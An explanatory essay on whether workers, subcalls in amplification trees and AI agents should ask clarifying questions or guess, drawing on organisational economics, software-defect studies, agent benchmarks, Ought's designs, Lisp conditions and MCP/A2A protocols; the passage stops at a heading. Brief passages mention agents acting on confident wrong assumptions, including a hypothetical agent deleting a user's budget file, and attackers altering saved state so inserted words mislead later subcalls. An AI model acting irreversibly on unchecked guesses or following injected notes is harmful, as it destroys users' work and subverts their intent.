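Questions also take up more time when people don't know where to send them. Arenas, Cabrales and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Information Transmission in Organizations*, model an organisation in which problems turn up anywhere in a fixed network and have to reach the right specialist through people who have only local information. They calculate the load beyond which the network collapses. Below that load, problems still pile up in transit. If a question about the grid goes to the finance office, then to the official and finally to the depot, it takes up the time of three people, two of whom can't answer it. In Garicano's model, too, a manager spends the time h whether or not she knows the answer.

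### Does cheaper asking send decisions upward?

Garicano's model makes testable predictions: workers should learn more and decide more for themselves if knowledge becomes easier to acquire, but learn less and refer more decisions to their managers if communication becomes easier. Easier communication could raise or lower the number of people a manager can support, or leave it unchanged. For example, if the official's answers take three minutes instead of six but analysts then refer 40 percent of their tasks instead of 20, she can still support 50 analysts.

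*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) tests the prediction on American and European manufacturers. The 2013 discussion paper that preceded it illustrates the prediction with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago an ambassador might have had to decide about war and peace because he couldn't ask his government in time. Today he can ask, so he decides little. A nurse with modern information technology can diagnose many conditions that once required a doctor.

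The researchers interviewed plant managers at about 1,000 firms and combined their answers with records of the firms' technology. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided about hiring, new products and marketing. They used enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that brings together a firm's data on orders, stocks, machines and staff, as a proxy for easier access to knowledge, and intranets as a proxy for easier communication.

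Plant managers had slightly more autonomy in firms with ERP and slightly less in firms with intranets, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation in each case. In firms that used software for design and manufacturing, factory workers had more freedom to set their own pace and tasks, and more people reported directly to the plant manager. Workers had less freedom in firms with intranets, but that difference was not statistically significant.

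The opposite signs are the most persuasive result because the main rival explanations don't predict them. If the technologies mattered because they helped plants coordinate with each other, both should have given plant managers more autonomy. If they mattered because they let headquarters see what plants were doing, both should have reduced it.

Showing that the technology caused the difference is harder. Firms near Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP supplier SAP has its headquarters, were more likely to adopt ERP, and Bloom and his co-authors used this accident of geography to estimate its effect. For intranets they used differences between countries in the price of telephone lines. Each method supported the theory when used alone. When they combined the two, only the result for ERP remained even weakly significant, and they admit that location and telephone prices predict adoption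 less well than they would like.

Pay records also fit the model, though pay is only a rough measure of what someone knows. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe a study of French manufacturers between 2002 and 2007, with 553,125 yearly observations of firms. Average pay was €27.17 an hour in firms with a single layer of staff. The lowest layer earned €18.15 in firms with two layers and €16.91 in firms with three. When a firm added a layer, average pay in its existing layers fell. The model predicts this because, in it, people who can refer hard problems to someone else need to know less.

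Garicano and Hubbard estimate in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* that American law firms produce at least 30 percent more because lawyers divide the work so that experts take the hard problems. They fitted a version of the model to data on lawyers' earnings, so the estimate depends on the model being right.

None of these studies counted the questions people asked. They inferred the number from people's earnings and from who was allowed to make which decisions. Still, they suggest that a city should expect more questions if it gives its analysts a chat line to the official, and fewer questions that the depot's files can answer if it gives them those files.

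### What changes when the manager can be copied

If a parent in an amplification tree creates b subcalls and each returns a question with probability q, the parent has an average of bq extra messages to read. With 16 subcalls and a 20 percent chance that each returns a question, the average is 3.2 messages, and the chance of at least one question is 97 percent.

This load doesn't grow with the size of the tree as long as each parent can answer its own subcalls. A tree with three levels of subcalls and 16 subcalls per parent has 4,368 subcalls, which produce about 870 questions. Those questions are spread across 273 parents, or about three each.

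The trouble starts when parents can't answer and pass questions up. Let r be the share of questions that each parent below the top has to pass on. The call at the top then receives, on average,

bq(1 + br + (br)² + …)

questions, with one term for each level of subcalls. If br is less than 1, questions from deep in the tree mostly get answered on the way, and the total stays small. If br is more than 1, each additional level sends the top more questions than the one above it. With 16 subcalls to a parent, the dividing line is r = 1/16, or about 6 percent. In the three-level tree, the top receives about eight questions if parents pass on 5 percent and about 234 if they pass on half.

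A tree can create a fresh copy of the parent for every question, which a human organisation can't do with a busy official. No subcall has to wait behind another, so a six-minute answer takes six minutes however many questions there are. Garicano's limit on the number of workers also disappears. Each answer still uses up something, but it is computing power, which the tree's owner can buy more of, rather than part of one person's day.

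Copying the parent doesn't remove the limit on how much each copy can read. Some call eventually has to combine the results, and everything it needs for that must fit into its context, the text a model can take in at once. Three short questions are trivial for a present-day orchestrator but not for the low-bandwidth workers in Christiano's scheme. If each question is 12 words long, like the one about the depot fire, 3.2 questions come to about 38 words, which is roughly where Christiano starts to feel pretty unsafe. The parent also has to read its own assignment and the answers.

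Separate copies can also give incompatible replies. One copy of the official might tell the analyst who is pricing diesel buses to use the purchase price, while another tells the analyst who is pricing electric buses to use the lifetime cost. Each reply is sensible on its own, but the resulting figures can't be meaningfully compared. Copies with identical context and no randomness would give the same answer to the same question, but here the two analysts asked different questions.

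Some of Galbraith's remedies fit a tree, but others conflict with its design. A rule such as "cost means lifetime cost" can go into every subcall's instructions, adding a few words of context each time. Slack means using extra compute to run a subcall again after its question has been answered. Sideways contact is impossible if subcalls can reach only their parents. Self-contained units would require bigger subtasks that include more of the surrounding plan, which Christiano argues against on security grounds.

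Copying a parent doesn't supply facts it lacks, so a thousand copies of the official would know no more than the official does about whether the council cares more about this year's budget or the next twenty years. An idealised tree can copy the top call with all the information it was given, but the council is a group of people who meet once a week, so questions about what it wants have to wait in a queue. At six minutes each, eight questions would take the council 48 minutes, and 234 would take more than 23 hours.

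Many of those 234 questions would probably be the same. If dozens of them are about which price to use, the council needs to answer only once, provided that somebody notices the repetition. Copies of the parent could sort the questions, 16 at a time, and send up a short list. But a copy that receives 15 questions about prices and one about whether the depot can recharge the buses may summarise all 16 as "clarify cost", which leaves out the depot question.

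## When is asking cheaper than guessing?

An analyst with a doubt about an assignment has to judge whether it is worth the official's time. In simple cases she needs only four quantities. Let p be the chance that her best guess is wrong, r the chance that asking would settle the matter, L the cost of redoing the work after a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking and waiting for a reply. If she guesses, she can expect to lose pL. If she asks, she pays c for certain, and she still loses L when her guess is wrong and the reply doesn't help, so her expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

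p × r × L > c.

Suppose she has to find out what an electric bus costs, and there is a 30 percent chance that the official wants the lifetime cost when she would have guessed the purchase price. Redoing the comparison would take ten hours. She would wait an hour for the official's reply, and nine replies in ten settle the matter. Asking then saves her an average of p × r × L = 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7 hours of rework, which is more than the hour she spends waiting. On average, she loses 3 hours if she guesses and 1.3 if she asks, including the wait. With these figures, she should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 11 percent.

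She has to estimate p herself. If she works with purchase prices all day, she may put the chance of a wrong guess at 5 percent. Her expected loss is then 0.45 hours under the rule, so she guesses, and she loses an average of 1.7 hours more than if she had asked. If it has never occurred to her that "cost" could mean anything else, her p is zero, and she won't ask under the rule however large L is. The same is true of an analyst who believes in the depot fire. A nervous analyst overestimates p instead. If she puts it at 30 percent when it is really 2 percent, she spends an hour asking to save an average of 11 minutes.

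She can also misjudge L. Ten hours is the right figure only if somebody catches the mistake while she can still redo the work.

### Do mistakes cost more the later they come to light?

Software engineers have argued about L for decades. Barry Boehm reported in 1976, and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, that mistakes become far more expensive to fix as a project goes on. His best-known chart shows the cost rising about a hundredfold on large projects before the software reaches the customer, and less steeply on small ones. If the analyst's ten hours grew a hundredfold to a thousand, she should ask whenever her guess has more than about a 1 in 900 chance of being wrong.

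It makes sense that a mistake in the requirements would cost more to fix the later someone finds it, since one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code. But the evidence for this is much weaker than its fame suggests. In *Diseased disciplines*, the software developer Laurent Bossavit traced one popular source, a 1999 conference presentation by Robert Grady. People cite it for a chart showing this rise in cost, but Grady's actual chart covers only mistakes found after release, and compares those that arose early in the project with those that arose late. Grady had also admitted in 1989, in what was probably the same study, that he had no accurate record of repair times and had borrowed averages from other studies.

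According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Bossavit also found that Boehm had misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which supported the opposite conclusion by two to one.

One reader of Bossavit's post replied that nobody needs statistics to see that a bad early decision gets harder to change as more code depends on it. The reader also pointed out a flaw in the statistics. Mistakes that stay hidden long tend to be in complicated code, where any repair is hard, so late repairs could take more work even if the delay itself did no harm.

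Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found only nine sources with data from real projects on whether mistakes take longer to fix the later they are found, and often could not get the data. They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time by the minute. The typical mistake in the requirements took 13 minutes to fix if found in a requirements review, 10 in tests of individual pieces of code, 33 in tests of the combined pieces, and 24 in tests of the whole system. Repair times varied so much that these differences could be due to chance. The only clear increase was for mistakes made in planning, where the repair time rose from 8 minutes to 24.

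The teams were unusually disciplined. They all used the Team Software Process, which has developers inspect their work early and often, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. Half of the projects lasted 61 days or less, and the data stop before delivery, so they don't include mistakes that customers found. Menzies and colleagues also report medians and 90th percentiles, whereas the rule uses the average. A mistake that takes three months to fix takes as long as more than 2,000 ten-minute repairs, but if such mistakes are rare, they won't affect either figure.

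So the hundredfold increase is not a general law, and there is no standard multiplier to put into the rule. It is still reasonable to expect a mistake to become harder to correct as other work comes to depend on it. Menzies and colleagues accept that the old pattern may still hold for very large systems and for basic design decisions, such as those for an aircraft carrier. Redoing the bus comparison takes ten hours whether the official spots the mistake this week or next month, but it won't help if the council has signed a contract for 200 buses by then.

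### What developers do with unclear requests

Every developer interviewed for *Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025) said that when a requirement (a statement of what software has to do) is unclear, the first step is to ask clarifying questions. Records of what developers do don't match this.

K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd*, studied 50 random feature requests for the messaging app Signal and the social network Mastodon. Annotators found 34 of them ambiguous, incomplete or both. Developers asked for no clarification in 39 of the 50 discussions, and since only 16 requests had no defect, at least 23 defective ones went without a question. When developers did ask, they mostly wanted to know what the user was trying to achieve, as in "Do you have a specific Play Store rule in mind for that?"

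Some of this silence is sensible. Developers often closed a request or told the user about an existing feature that would do the job. If they weren't going to build anything, L was zero and an ambiguous word in the request didn't matter. But they also built some features without asking. K C and colleagues don't report how often those features were wrong, so we can't tell whether the developers were careless or good at guessing.

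Developers at a company with more formal habits also asked few questions. In *Analysis of Trajectories of Clarifying Communication of Requirements*, Sheoran (2015) sorted online discussions of 237 requirements in an IBM project whose managers wanted every decision on record. Forty-seven percent showed no sign of clarification. Another 40 percent followed a pattern called "back-to-draft", which Sheoran considers poor communication, and fewer than 9 percent followed a healthy pattern.

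Surveys suggest that unclear requirements contribute to project failures, but they don't show how many of those failures a question would have prevented. *Req-Space* (2026) cites a 2018 survey by the Project Management Institute in which 35 percent of respondents named inaccurate requirements gathering as one of up to three main causes of failed projects in their organisations.

*Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (2026) reports a survey of teams in the European Rover Challenge, a robotics competition. Many estimated that they spent 20 to 40 percent of their time going back over earlier work, often because they found a flawed assumption only when they tested the rover. But more teams complained of late suppliers (59 percent) than of communication problems (42 percent), and clarifying questions would not have sped up deliveries.

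### AI agents with part of the task missing

An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, also has to choose between asking and guessing when a user leaves something out. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle this choice by removing information from the instructions for tasks that leading models could already do, at least in part.

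A language model first split each set of instructions into pieces and labelled each piece as part of the goal, a constraint, an input (such as which file to use) or background context. It also scored how badly the task would suffer without the piece and how easily an agent could guess it. Pu and colleagues ranked the pieces by

criticality × (1 − guessability),

which is roughly L × p. They deleted one or two pieces at a time and had agents attempt each damaged task several times, to see whether the missing information made them fail always, sometimes or never. They threw out cases in which the deletion had simply produced a different task, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users.

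The final set had 285 damaged tasks. Of these, 100 required agents to combine software tools, 85 came from a simulated software company and 100 were code repairs. Agents could ask a simulated user for help, a model that had the original instructions but answered only questions about the missing pieces.

These are the results for the tool tasks. A model "solved" a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

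| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with pieces missing | Solved with pieces missing, when able to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The scores in the first column are perfect because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that those three models had already solved. Asking recovered a little over half of what Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had lost. It helped much less in the simulated company, where it added 4 to 7 percentage points. In code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of its attempts, and its score rose from 69 to 91 percent. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of its attempts and gained nothing, though it had started higher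 than GPT-5.2, at 79 percent.

According to a model that Pu and colleagues used as a judge, GPT-5.2 asks too many questions and the Gemini models ask too few. The judge found needless questions in 38 percent of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included any. It found too few questions in 27 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's attempts and 31 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's.

Pu and colleagues also calculated the improvement per question. Gemini 3 Pro did best by that measure in the simulated company, where it asked in only 18 percent of its attempts. But a high average doesn't mean a model asks the right amount. Under the rule, it should keep asking as long as the benefit of the next question outweighs the burden of asking it, even if that question helps less than earlier ones. GPT-5.2's many questions improved its code repair results by 22 percentage points, and whether that justifies them depends on the value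 of the user's time, which Pu and colleagues did not estimate.

They did test whether an agent takes that value into account. In one version, they told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer. In another, the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 266 questions over 300 attempts in the first version and 124 in the second, compared with 186 when told nothing about the user's time. Asking 80 more questions raised its average score for partial progress by 2.3 points, while asking 62 fewer lowered it by 6.6. Sonnet 4.5 therefore responds to c, but it seems to have left out some questions that it needed to ask the executive.

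Agents also misjudge p. When Pu and colleagues replaced part of the instructions with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting that part could be less harmful because agents might notice the gap.

A good answer helps only if the agent can act on it. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user who starts with incomplete instructions, reveals the rest gradually and criticises the work along the way. It reports that this roughly halves the strongest models' success rate on the same programming tasks. Failing to get information from the user was rarely the only problem. Agents also forgot requirements and introduced bugs as feedback accumulated. So r in the rule has to cover both whether the user knows the answer and what the agent does with the reply.

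Agents may also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) varied when an agent received missing information. Information about the goal helped only in the first 10 percent of a run, while information about inputs, such as which data to use, was still useful until about halfway. The later the information came, the more computing the agent had wasted. In 300 sessions where models could choose when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one leading model never asked.

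### How people and models choose a reading

Someone who doesn't ask has to choose an interpretation, and people and models do this differently. Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, studied 500 questions from a Reddit forum for people who worry that their question is stupid. They call a question poorly posed if people can't agree on a main interpretation even after thinking about what the asker wants. For example, someone asked why the TI-84 calculator was still "so huge". One person explained why it was popular in schools, but the asker wanted to know why it was so bulky.

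The researchers had models list the possible readings of each question, then checked which of them each answer addressed. People's answers covered 44 percent of the readings on average. Answers by 12 models covered 77 percent, even though the models were told to use at most five sentences. People tended to pick a few readings and let the asker correct them, while the models tried to address every reading at once. The lists may somewhat exaggerate the gap, because models wrote them and annotators judged only 76 percent of a sample of the readings to be sound.

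Covering several readings of a request avoids having to ask and lowers the chance of missing the right one. This would work well for the price of a bus, since the analyst could report both the purchase price and the lifetime cost and let the official choose. It is less useful when each reading requires hours of separate work, and an agent that has to change a program usually can't change it in two incompatible ways.

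When models must commit to one reading, they may not pick the one people would. Even where people mostly agreed on a reading, models tended to agree on a different one or to remain divided. People mostly took "Why can't I get drunk?" to be about how the asker was drinking, while models discussed the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol. A model's confidence in its reading is therefore a poor guide to p.

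### Going ahead and stating the assumption

An analyst can also state her assumption and start work. Suppose she writes to the official, "I'm using the purchase price unless you want the lifetime cost," and carries on while she waits. If she has guessed wrong, the correction reaches her after an hour, so she loses one hour of work instead of ten. With the earlier figures, her expected loss is

0.3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.57 hours,

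or about 34 minutes. That is better than the 1.3 hours she would lose by waiting for the reply, and far better than the three she would lose by guessing silently.

The note saves her this work only if the official sees it early. If she mentions the assumption only in her finished report, that may keep a wrong figure from reaching the council, but the official will still have to send her back to the beginning three times in ten.

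*Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (Naik, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which models repair questions before answering them. One agent decided whether a question was incomplete or ambiguous, and another rewrote it and explained the change. This improved the answers and shortened the exchanges with people, except when the question already had enough context. But the asker has to see the rewritten question to know what the model answered.

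Stating assumptions also has limits, even when the report is delivered early. An analyst can't state an assumption she doesn't know she is making, so in a report on maintenance costs after the depot fire, she won't write "assuming there was a fire". Notes also don't help if there are too many of them. If a report rests on ten independent assumptions, each 90 percent likely to be right, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is wrong. Checking all ten may be more work for an official than answering one question at the start.

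Guessing and then reporting the assumption is most dangerous when the next step is irreversible. An analyst can redo a table of prices, but if an agent assumes that "the old file" means last year's budget and deletes it, the user will read about the assumption only after the budget is gone.

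## What can a stateless subcall send back besides an answer?

If replies are free text, a subcall asked about the depot fire needs no memory or special command to reply, "There was no depot fire." Its parent is usually still running when the reply arrives, so the parent can drop the question and ask a better one.

But a plain tree has no way to continue the exchange. The subcall ends when it replies, and anything the parent adds goes to a new copy that has none of the old one's work. It also has no rule for what a parent must do with a reply that isn't an answer. A parent filling in a table of costs may copy the figure from a reply and leave out the warning beside it.

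### Ought's mechanisms, applied to the buses

Ought's taxonomy of amplification mechanisms starts with plain recursion, which is an ordinary amplification tree, and adds features to it. Suppose a parent asks, "What does an electric bus cost?" The subcall collects 12 quotations before it notices that "cost" is ambiguous, and replies, "Purchase price or lifetime cost?" The parent can ask again, specifying lifetime cost, but the new subcall has to collect the quotations again unless the first one included them in its reply.

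With human workers, the parent may not know the answer to a clarifying question either. Each person has only 15 minutes, which waiting for every subcall would soon use up, so Ought prefers to give the workspace to someone else when the reply arrives. The person who reads "Purchase price or lifetime cost?" may therefore not be the one who asked about cost, and can only look for a clue in the notes the previous worker left.

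Pointers, which are references to text that a worker can open or pass on unread, solve part of this. Ought introduced them so that workers could handle material too large for one message, such as a book, but they could also carry context. The parent could attach the council's whole file to the question about cost, and the subcall would open it only if needed. The subcall could also return a pointer to its 12 quotations, and the parent could pass that to the next subcall without reading the quotations. But a subcall that doesn't detect the ambiguity in "cost" has no reason to open the file.

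The idea of follow-up messages comes from Christiano's strong HCH. There, according to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), copies of Hugh can also write to one another directly and share an external memory. In Ought's version, a parent creates a worker and gets @1, a pointer to the worker before it has seen anything. The parent sends the question about cost to @1 and gets back a reply and @2, a pointer to the worker as it is after that exchange. If the reply is "Purchase price or lifetime cost?", the parent can send "lifetime cost" to @2, which already has the quotations.

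The saved version doesn't change when somebody writes to it, so the parent could also send "purchase price" to @2 and get a second figure based on the same quotations, from a worker that has no record of the first request. Workers can also put these pointers in messages, so a subcall comparing seats could receive a pointer to the worker studying the grid. That would give it something like a colleague at the next desk, which Hugh's copies lack.

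Follow-up messages also weaken the case for having a tree. If a parent can question the same capable subcall without limit, the parent may do the whole job in one long conversation, and the work is no longer split into small pieces that somebody can check.

In all these designs, a subcall's reply is final once it is sent. Ought's persistent workspaces stay open instead, and the system keeps offering each one to new workers, who can improve it or leave it alone. Suppose the workspace about the depot fire has already returned a figure, and a later worker who knows the depot corrects the reply to "There was no fire, but costs rose for other reasons." The system then marks the parent workspace as stale, meaning that somebody has to look at it again. If the parent's reply changes too, the workspace above it becomes stale. Changes also affect child workspaces. If someone edits the parent's question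 to ask for the lifetime cost, the workspace for pricing the buses becomes stale.

This lets a worker repair a mistake that its original recipient missed, without anyone having to persuade the parent to reopen the matter. But each worker sees only one workspace, so a program has to choose which workspace to show next. Ought suggests that cycling through all of them may be enough in theory. That would be slow in practice, and the council would still have to decide when to stop and act on the latest answer.

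### Looking up the tree instead of asking

Ought also proposes a command called "reflect", which turns the tree of workspaces into data that a worker can examine through further subcalls. If that data includes the worker's parent and earlier ancestors, the worker can sometimes settle an ambiguity without asking anybody.

In Ought's example, a worker needs to know which unit would be most useful. Instead of interrupting its parent to ask, it can have a new subcall work this out from the tree of calls above. If the parent is adding up figures in hectares, the new subcall can find those figures and recommend hectares.

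A subcall pricing buses could also follow the pointer up to the council's question about replacing the fleet and infer that the lifetime cost is probably more useful. This context is available even if no one remembers to supply it, unlike a purpose that the official has to include in the assignment.

Ought adds the condition that the workers' reasons must be mostly in the text. If a human parent wanted the purchase price for a reason she never wrote down, her workspace won't contain that reason. The tree may also be so large that workers who each see a small part can't make sense of it. Ought suspects a bootstrapping problem here, because the system may be unable to reason about large computations in small local steps unless it can already reflect. "Reflect" also reveals the parent question, which Christiano's low-bandwidth scheme tries to hide, and a worker who can read a plan may still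 not notice that it is bad.

Some questions have no answer anywhere in the tree because only the council knows what it wants. Unlike a saved worker, the council remembers what people ask it and can't return to an earlier state. Ought offers two ways to consult such a party. One is a pointer that workers can't copy. A worker who passes it on loses it, and it works for only one message, but the reply includes a new pointer. Only one subcall at a time can then write to the council, so dozens of workers can't send it the same question at once. The other way is for the whole tree to finish and return the question as its result. The council answers, and the tree runs again with a pointer to everything the council has said so far. If the workspaces persist, only those that depended on the new information need further work.

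### A typed reply

These mechanisms give a subcall more ways to communicate, but they don't determine what its parent does with a warning. Typed replies would help, because each would have a label and a rule for how the parent should handle it. Four types of reply cover most of what an analyst could usefully tell the official.

| Form | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A result and the assumptions behind it | The lifetime cost, assuming 15 years of use |
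| Question | What the subcall needs to know, and its work so far | "Purchase price or lifetime cost? Quotations attached." |
| Flag | A defect and the reason for suspecting it | "There was no depot fire. The depot's incident log for 2021 is empty." |
| Rewrite | A better task and the reason for preferring it | "Find out first how many buses the depot can charge." |

A parent could handle them as follows.

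```
get_result(task, budget):
    notes = empty
    while budget > 0:
        reply = subcall(task, notes, budget)
        budget = budget - reply.spent      # always at least 1

        if reply is ANSWER:
            if its assumptions fit: return it, with the assumptions
            else: add a correction to notes

        if reply is QUESTION:
            if the parent knows the answer: add it to notes
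            else: return QUESTION and notes to the next level up

        if reply is FLAG:
            check the reason               # also uses budget
            if it holds: return FLAG and drop the task
            else: add the result of the check to notes

        if reply is REWRITE:
            if the new task serves the purpose better: task = new task
            else: add the reason for keeping the old one to notes

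    return FLAG("budget used up", task, notes)
```

Suppose the parent has a budget of 30 calls to find the cost of a bus. The first subcall uses one and returns a question. The parent writes "lifetime cost" in the notes and tries again. The second uses 12 and returns an answer that assumes 15 years of use. The parent is also planning for 15 years, so it accepts the answer and has 17 calls left.

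The budget follows Ought's design for recursion, in which a worker limits how much each subcall may use and deducts what it actually used. Every attempt uses at least one call, so a parent and a subcall can't refer a task back and forth forever. When the budget runs out, the next level up gets a flag describing the unfinished task, so nobody mistakes a failure for an answer. At the top of the tree, questions and flags go to whoever asked the original question.

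The labels help only if the subcall uses the right one. A subcall that treats the depot fire as fact will return an answer, perhaps listing "none" under assumptions.

A simpler version leaves the reply unchanged and adds a place for complaints. *Florian Dietz's Shortform* recommends ending any important prompt that will run many times with a request to report anything unclear in a separate feedback tag. The prompt's author can then improve it for later runs. The feedback can help the current run only if somebody reads it before using the answer.

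### Error codes, exceptions and restarts

Programmers have long dealt with a similar problem. One function calls another, which may call a third, and the third may be unable to do its job. *Beyond Exception Handling*, a chapter of Peter Seibel's textbook *Practical Common Lisp*, compares the ways programming languages let that function report the failure.

Suppose a program compares bus fleets. Its top function calls a middle function that adds up the costs of 12 bus models, and the middle function calls a bottom function that prices one model. One quotation is unclear about whether the price includes the battery.

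In C, the bottom function would return an error code, such as −1. If the programmer forgot to make the middle function check for it, the program would add −1 to the total and carry on. A warning in free text can get lost in much the same way.

Java and Python use exceptions. An exception passes up from caller to caller until it reaches one that handles it, so a caller that forgets to check for errors can't mistake it for a price. But the exception ends every function it passes through. If only the top function can decide about the battery, the middle function's work on the other 11 models is lost. The top function must then do the middle one's job itself or change something and call it again, which can require knowing in detail how the lower functions work.

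The same loss could be large in a tree. Suppose each parent has 16 subcalls, there are three levels of subcalls, and one at the bottom has a question that only the top-level call can answer. If its parent and grandparent both end in order to pass the question up, and everything else below the grandparent has finished, the results of 270 calls are lost. Caching, which Ought suggests, means storing every reply for reuse. It would recover most of those results, because new calls could ask the same questions and get the stored answers. But it would also return a stored complaint to any parent that repeated a faulty question without changing it.

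Common Lisp separates deciding how to recover from carrying out the recovery. When the bottom function finds the unclear quotation, it signals a condition, an object that describes the problem, and waits. The system searches up the chain of calls for a handler, code that can choose what to do, without ending any of the functions in progress. The handler then chooses a restart, one of several ways to continue that the lower functions offer.

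The log-reading program in *Beyond Exception Handling* has three restarts for a badly formed entry: use a replacement value, retry with corrected text, or skip the entry. In the bus program, these would mean supplying a price, correcting the quotation or leaving out that model. The functions that can continue after the error provide the options, and a function with more information about the purpose selects one.

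A handler at the top can also set a general policy for every function below it, such as always adding the battery when a quotation is unclear. If a handler declines to act, the search continues further up. If no handler deals with an error, the program keeps the work in progress and escalates to a programmer by opening a debugger, where they can see the problem and choose from the same list of restarts.

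*Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition* explains that a handler may not have access to the local details of the function that signalled a condition, so the condition object represents the relevant state explicitly. When a subcall in a tree returns a flag, the flag likewise needs to include its reason, because the parent doesn't have the information the subcall had.

Kent Pitman, who wrote about this system, called condition handling "primarily a protocol matter" (quoted in jjwiseman, 2002, *Condition Handling*). Both sides must agree beforehand on which problems can arise and what the caller may do about them. The log-reading function signals because its programmer wrote a test for badly formed entries, but the question about the depot fire would pass any test of form.

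### How current protocols let an agent ask

Common Lisp can keep the lower function waiting because the whole program is in memory. Developers of AI systems often can't rely on that, since thousands of requests may be spread across many interchangeable machines. Several recent protocols for messages between programs deal with this by saving the work and closing the call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications, called clients, to outside tools and data, which servers provide. Until July 2026, a server that needed more information could send the client a question while the original request stayed active, as Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explains. This resembled Lisp's arrangement. The version of 28 July replaced it with the method in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*:

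1. The client sends a request.
2. The server returns a list of questions, usually with a block of saved state, and the request ends.
3. The client gets the answers from the user or elsewhere.
4. The client sends the original request again, with the answers and an exact copy of the saved state.

The server doesn't have to keep any state between the two requests, so a different machine can handle the second one. If the client leaves out something essential, the server should request it again. This closely resembles Ought's idea of ending the whole computation with a question and rerunning it with the reply.

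Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* shows that MCP's Ruby library delivers questions to the calling program as an exception. The exception ends the call, but it contains the questions and the saved state, so the caller has what it needs to continue.

For longer jobs, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension in which the server keeps the job and gives the client an identifier. The client periodically checks the job's status. If the status is "input_required", the client sends answers to the listed questions and the same job continues. Each question has a unique key so that an answer can't be matched to the wrong question. If the client answers only some of the questions, the job can stay in that state until the remaining answers arrive.

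The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents give one another work. An agent can reply with a single stateless message or open a task that has a history and can pause, according to *Life of a Task*. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists "input required" as an interrupted state, which a task can leave, and "completed" and "failed" as terminal states. An agent can also end a task by rejecting it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lets a later message refer to earlier tasks by identifier, so a client could send a corrected task that points back to the rejected one.

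These are the closest matches for the four forms of typed reply.

| Form | MCP's Tasks extension | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with assumptions | Completed | Completed |
| Question | Input required | Input required |
| Flag with reason | Completed, with the reason in the result | Rejected, with the reason in a message |
| Proposed rewrite | No state of its own | No state of its own |

Both protocols have a clear place for questions but not for objections. In the MCP extension, "failed" is only for errors in the protocol itself, so a tool that runs and reports an error has still "completed" its task. A client that checks only the status would therefore treat the reply "There was no depot fire" as a success, just as it would treat a figure for the rise in costs.

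AG-UI, a draft protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, is looser because an agent can interrupt its run and give any text as the reason. The run then ends, and a later message answers the interruption, citing its identifier. A subagent can also raise an interruption, and the protocol can record which subagent it was. This could get a subagent's question to a person with less risk that an orchestrator leaves it out of a summary.

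MCP servers must not assume that a client will answer or try again, and they must not ask for kinds of input that the client hasn't said it supports. Developers can also build a working channel that no model uses.

### What saved text can and can't keep

These arrangements use text in place of memory. The subcall that resumes the work may be a new copy, but it has the question, the notes and the answer to whatever the previous one asked.

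With human workers, the replacement is imperfect. Ought can't store a person's state of mind and return to it, so different people would answer the messages sent to @2. Ought hopes that reading the same workspace would put each of them in a roughly comparable state of mind. But if the first worker felt that one supplier's figures looked too good and didn't write that down, the next worker might use the figures without suspecting a problem.

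Even a careful worker has to write the notes before she knows the next question. Suppose she records the 12 prices but not which include a charger. If the parent then asks for the total cost of equipping the depot, her successor has to reopen all 12 quotations or guess.

Editing can lose information too. If a workspace keeps only its latest version, a worker who deletes the figure about the depot fire also deletes the evidence that anyone rejected it. A later worker may find the figure in another document and put it back. Keeping the old versions would prevent this, but workers would have more to read.

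AI models have an advantage here. A model's next step depends on its weights and the text it is given. If the system saves the entire text, including the model's reasoning, and gives it to the same model again, the model is in practically the same position as before. A summary doesn't restore that position, but long jobs often rely on summaries because the full text would be too expensive or wouldn't fit.

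Saved text also gets out of date. A quotation from March may not be valid in June, and the subcall that resumes the work cannot detect that three months have passed unless the text includes a date. MCP recommends that saved state expire after a short time, though mainly to stop someone from reusing it improperly.

Saved state can also be a security problem because other parties handle it. MCP servers must assume an attacker may have altered it and, if it affects what they do, must check that it is unchanged. In a tree of subcalls, a few words inserted into the notes could mislead every later subcall that relies on them.

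### What the extra replies cost

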